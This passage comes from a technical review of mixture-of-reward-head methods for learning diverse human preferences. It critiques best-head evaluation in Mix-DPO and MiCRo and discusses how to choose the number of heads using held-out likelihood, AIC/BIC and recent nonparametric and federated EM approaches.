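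Even a good head's average responsibility on its own style would not get close to 1, because Mix-DPO assigns each comparison separately. Suppose a head gives its style's preferred response a probability of 0.8, annotators choose that response 80% of the time, and the other two heads give every choice 0.5. The head's average responsibility on its style is then 0.39. A value of 0.35 could therefore reflect weak but real specialization, while 0.31 means the other heads predict that style better on average.

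The rewards of the generated reviews are stronger evidence that the heads differ:

| Policy | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Head 0 | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |
| Mixture, learned weights | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Mixture, weights fixed at 1/3 | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |

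Head 1 scores 0.088 higher than Head 2 on sentiment, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.004, so these two are not duplicates. But the heads don't match the styles cleanly, since Heads 0 and 1 are tied on informativeness and Heads 0 and 2 are nearly tied on grammar. The standard errors are for one trained model, so they don't show whether another run would produce the same heads. Training three heads with shuffled style labels would show how much of the difference arises even when there are no styles to learn.

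Learning the mixture weights made little difference. The largest improvement over fixed weights was 0.008, within about 1.4 standard errors. This is expected when the learned weights stay so close to one third.

The three separate GPT-2 models in the other version of Mix-DPO also differ, with sentiment scores of 0.747, 0.686 and 0.638 in an appendix. The main text describes these models as copies of one fine-tuned model, but the appendix describes copies fine-tuned for particular rewards. If the appendix is right, the models may have differed before Mix-DPO began. The combined grammar score is also inconsistent, at 0.465 in the main text and 0.232 in the appendix. The lower figure is more plausible because none of the three models scores above 0.243.

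### Why best-head scores are misleading

Chidambaram and colleagues score each known group with its best head, and *MiCRo* does the same for each attribute. This score does not depend on whether the mixture would use that head, so the best score can come from a head with a weight of zero.

It also hides heads that add little or nothing to the score. Four of *MiCRo*'s ten RPR heads between them produce the best scores on all nine attributes, so removing the other six would leave the average at 92.1%. Three heads would average 91.9%. On HelpSteer2, two of the five heads would score 80.8%, compared with 81.1% for all five.

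Adding heads can only raise a best-head score, even if the new heads represent nobody's preferences. *MiCRo*'s single-head baseline, for example, averages 65.9% on RPR. Adding a second head with exactly the opposite rewards raises the best-head average to 72.0% without any training, because the second head is right more than half the time wherever the first is right less than half the time.

Chance also inflates the best head's score. The RPR test set has between 53 and 104 comparisons per attribute. If ten heads all had a true accuracy of 66% and made independent errors, the best would score about 8 points above that on average. Real heads make correlated errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

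*MiCRo* includes a useful control for these effects, an ensemble with the same number of heads in which every head is trained on all the data with equal weight. The ensemble's best heads average 76.3% on RPR, about 10 points above the single head, even though its loss does not assign data to types. *MiCRo*'s mixture scores almost 16 points higher than the ensemble, so selection can't explain the mixture's whole advantage. Still, the ensemble is a much fairer baseline than a single head.

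A developer can remove the part of the score that is due to chance by choosing each group's head on one set of comparisons and scoring it on another. To solve the problem of unused heads as well, the mixture has to choose the head itself, using a few of a person's comparisons, and then predict that person's remaining choices, which is what the held-out gain measures. Tests of different methods should also use the same number of heads, which the EM-DPO tests did not.

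### How many heads?

Chidambaram and colleagues choose K by plotting accuracy and best-head margin on validation data from each known group. Accuracy shows no trend, but the margins peak at four heads or rise only slightly beyond that. They therefore use four heads for both GlobalOpinionQA, which has four countries, and MPI, which has only three planted personalities.

The reward margin is a weak criterion because larger rewards can raise it without changing which response scores higher. Taking the best head also favors mixtures with more heads (a larger K). The procedure also needs validation data from every group, which a developer who doesn't know the groups cannot deliberately collect.

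A fourth head may do little harm to prediction on MPI, but the later stage that minimizes the largest regret treats that head as a group. The largest regret reported on MPI is 3.44, for a learned group that may not match any of the three personalities.

A better rule is to compute the gain in held-out likelihood for each K and take the smallest K whose gain is within about one standard error of the best. Larger margins raise this likelihood only when the extra confidence is justified. The standard error should treat annotators as the independent units, since one person's comparisons share a type. Holding out whole annotators, and giving the E-step only a few of their choices, also tests whether the types apply to new people. The average gain can still miss a small minority, so the gains for each head also matter.

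Held-out likelihood can't be used to choose K when the data don't identify the types. In the MPI experiment, each person makes only one choice, so there is no second choice by the same person to predict.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compare models without held-out data by penalizing each parameter. For a model with $d$ parameters and maximum log-likelihood $\ell$ on $n$ observations, the score is $\ell - d$ under AIC and $\ell - \tfrac12 d\log n$ under BIC. Both select the model with the highest score.

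The AIC and BIC penalties can be far too high for reward heads. Suppose 1,000 annotators make 20 comparisons each, and two equally common types of annotator pick the first response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Separating the types raises the log-likelihood by about 3,170 nats. A second linear head with 4,096 features adds 4,097 parameters, including its mixture weight, so the penalty is 4,097 nats under AIC and about 14,150 under BIC. Both criteria would reject the second type, even though it contains half the population. With 30 features, the penalties would be 31 and about 107 nats, and both criteria would accept it.

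Weight decay and early stopping make the number of parameters a poor measure of a head's flexibility. The theory behind both criteria also fails when a mixture has too many heads, because a head with zero weight can have any parameters without changing the likelihood.

Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, do not fix the number of types, K, in advance. They estimate the distribution of tastes with many particles, each with a position (a set of reward weights) and a share of the population. Their algorithm alternates between moving all the particles by a few steps of gradient ascent and finding the best shares for the new positions. In their baseline simulation, 64 particles represent four true types.

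The log-likelihood is concave in the distribution of tastes, but not in the particles' positions. Li and colleagues prove that with enough particles, the algorithm approaches the best likelihood on any fixed dataset. This is much stronger than EM's guarantee of reaching a stationary point. The result requires bounded reward weights, because otherwise the best fit may require infinite weights.

The method covers Bradley–Terry rewards that are linear in fixed features, but a developer would face several obstacles in using it on a typical reward model. The theorem doesn't give the required number of particles in advance. The bound on statistical error scales as $(\log n)^{d+1}/n$ for $d$ features, so it is informative only when $d$ is small. The simulations use three features in the baseline case, whereas a reward model has thousands. Several particles can also represent one type, so the developer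 has to decide which to merge.

Li and colleagues also treat every observation as if it came from a different person. To identify the types, they have to exclude people with no preference and pairs of types with exactly opposite tastes. The reason affects any attempt to count types in anonymous data. If 60% of people have reward weights $\beta$ and 40% have $-\beta$, the probability of picking the first response is

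$$0.6\,\sigma(t) + 0.4\,\sigma(-t) = 0.2\,\sigma(t) + 0.8\cdot\tfrac12,$$

where $t$ is the reward difference under $\beta$. The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% have weights $\beta$ and everyone else is indifferent. Both populations have two types, but only one contains a dissenting minority. Linked comparisons from the same person would distinguish them.

Ibrahim, Gebraeel and Xie (2026), in *A Federated Generalized Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models*, start with several small mixtures and merge components that overlap. Each client runs EM on its own data. Around each new component's parameters, the client finds the largest ball in which every setting fits at least as well as the component's previous parameters, given the current responsibilities. A server merges components from different clients when their balls overlap, and the number of merged groups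 is the estimate of K.

The method still requires judgment, because each client must know its own number of components and the user sets the radius for the final merge. Ibrahim and colleagues verify their assumptions for Gaussian mixtures with equal variance in every direction. But neural heads violate the requirement that each component's objective be strongly concave, and two networks can give identical rewards even when their parameters are far apart.

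For reward heads, comparing predictions makes more sense. A developer can start with a large K, merge the two heads whose reward differences are most similar on held-out comparisons, retrain briefly, and check whether the held-out gain falls for any group of annotators. *MiCRo*'s experiments support starting with many heads, since too few reduced the best-head scores while extra heads did little harm. But with more heads, the router also needed more labeled examples to train well, so redundant heads are a drawback even when the best-head score doesn't show it.
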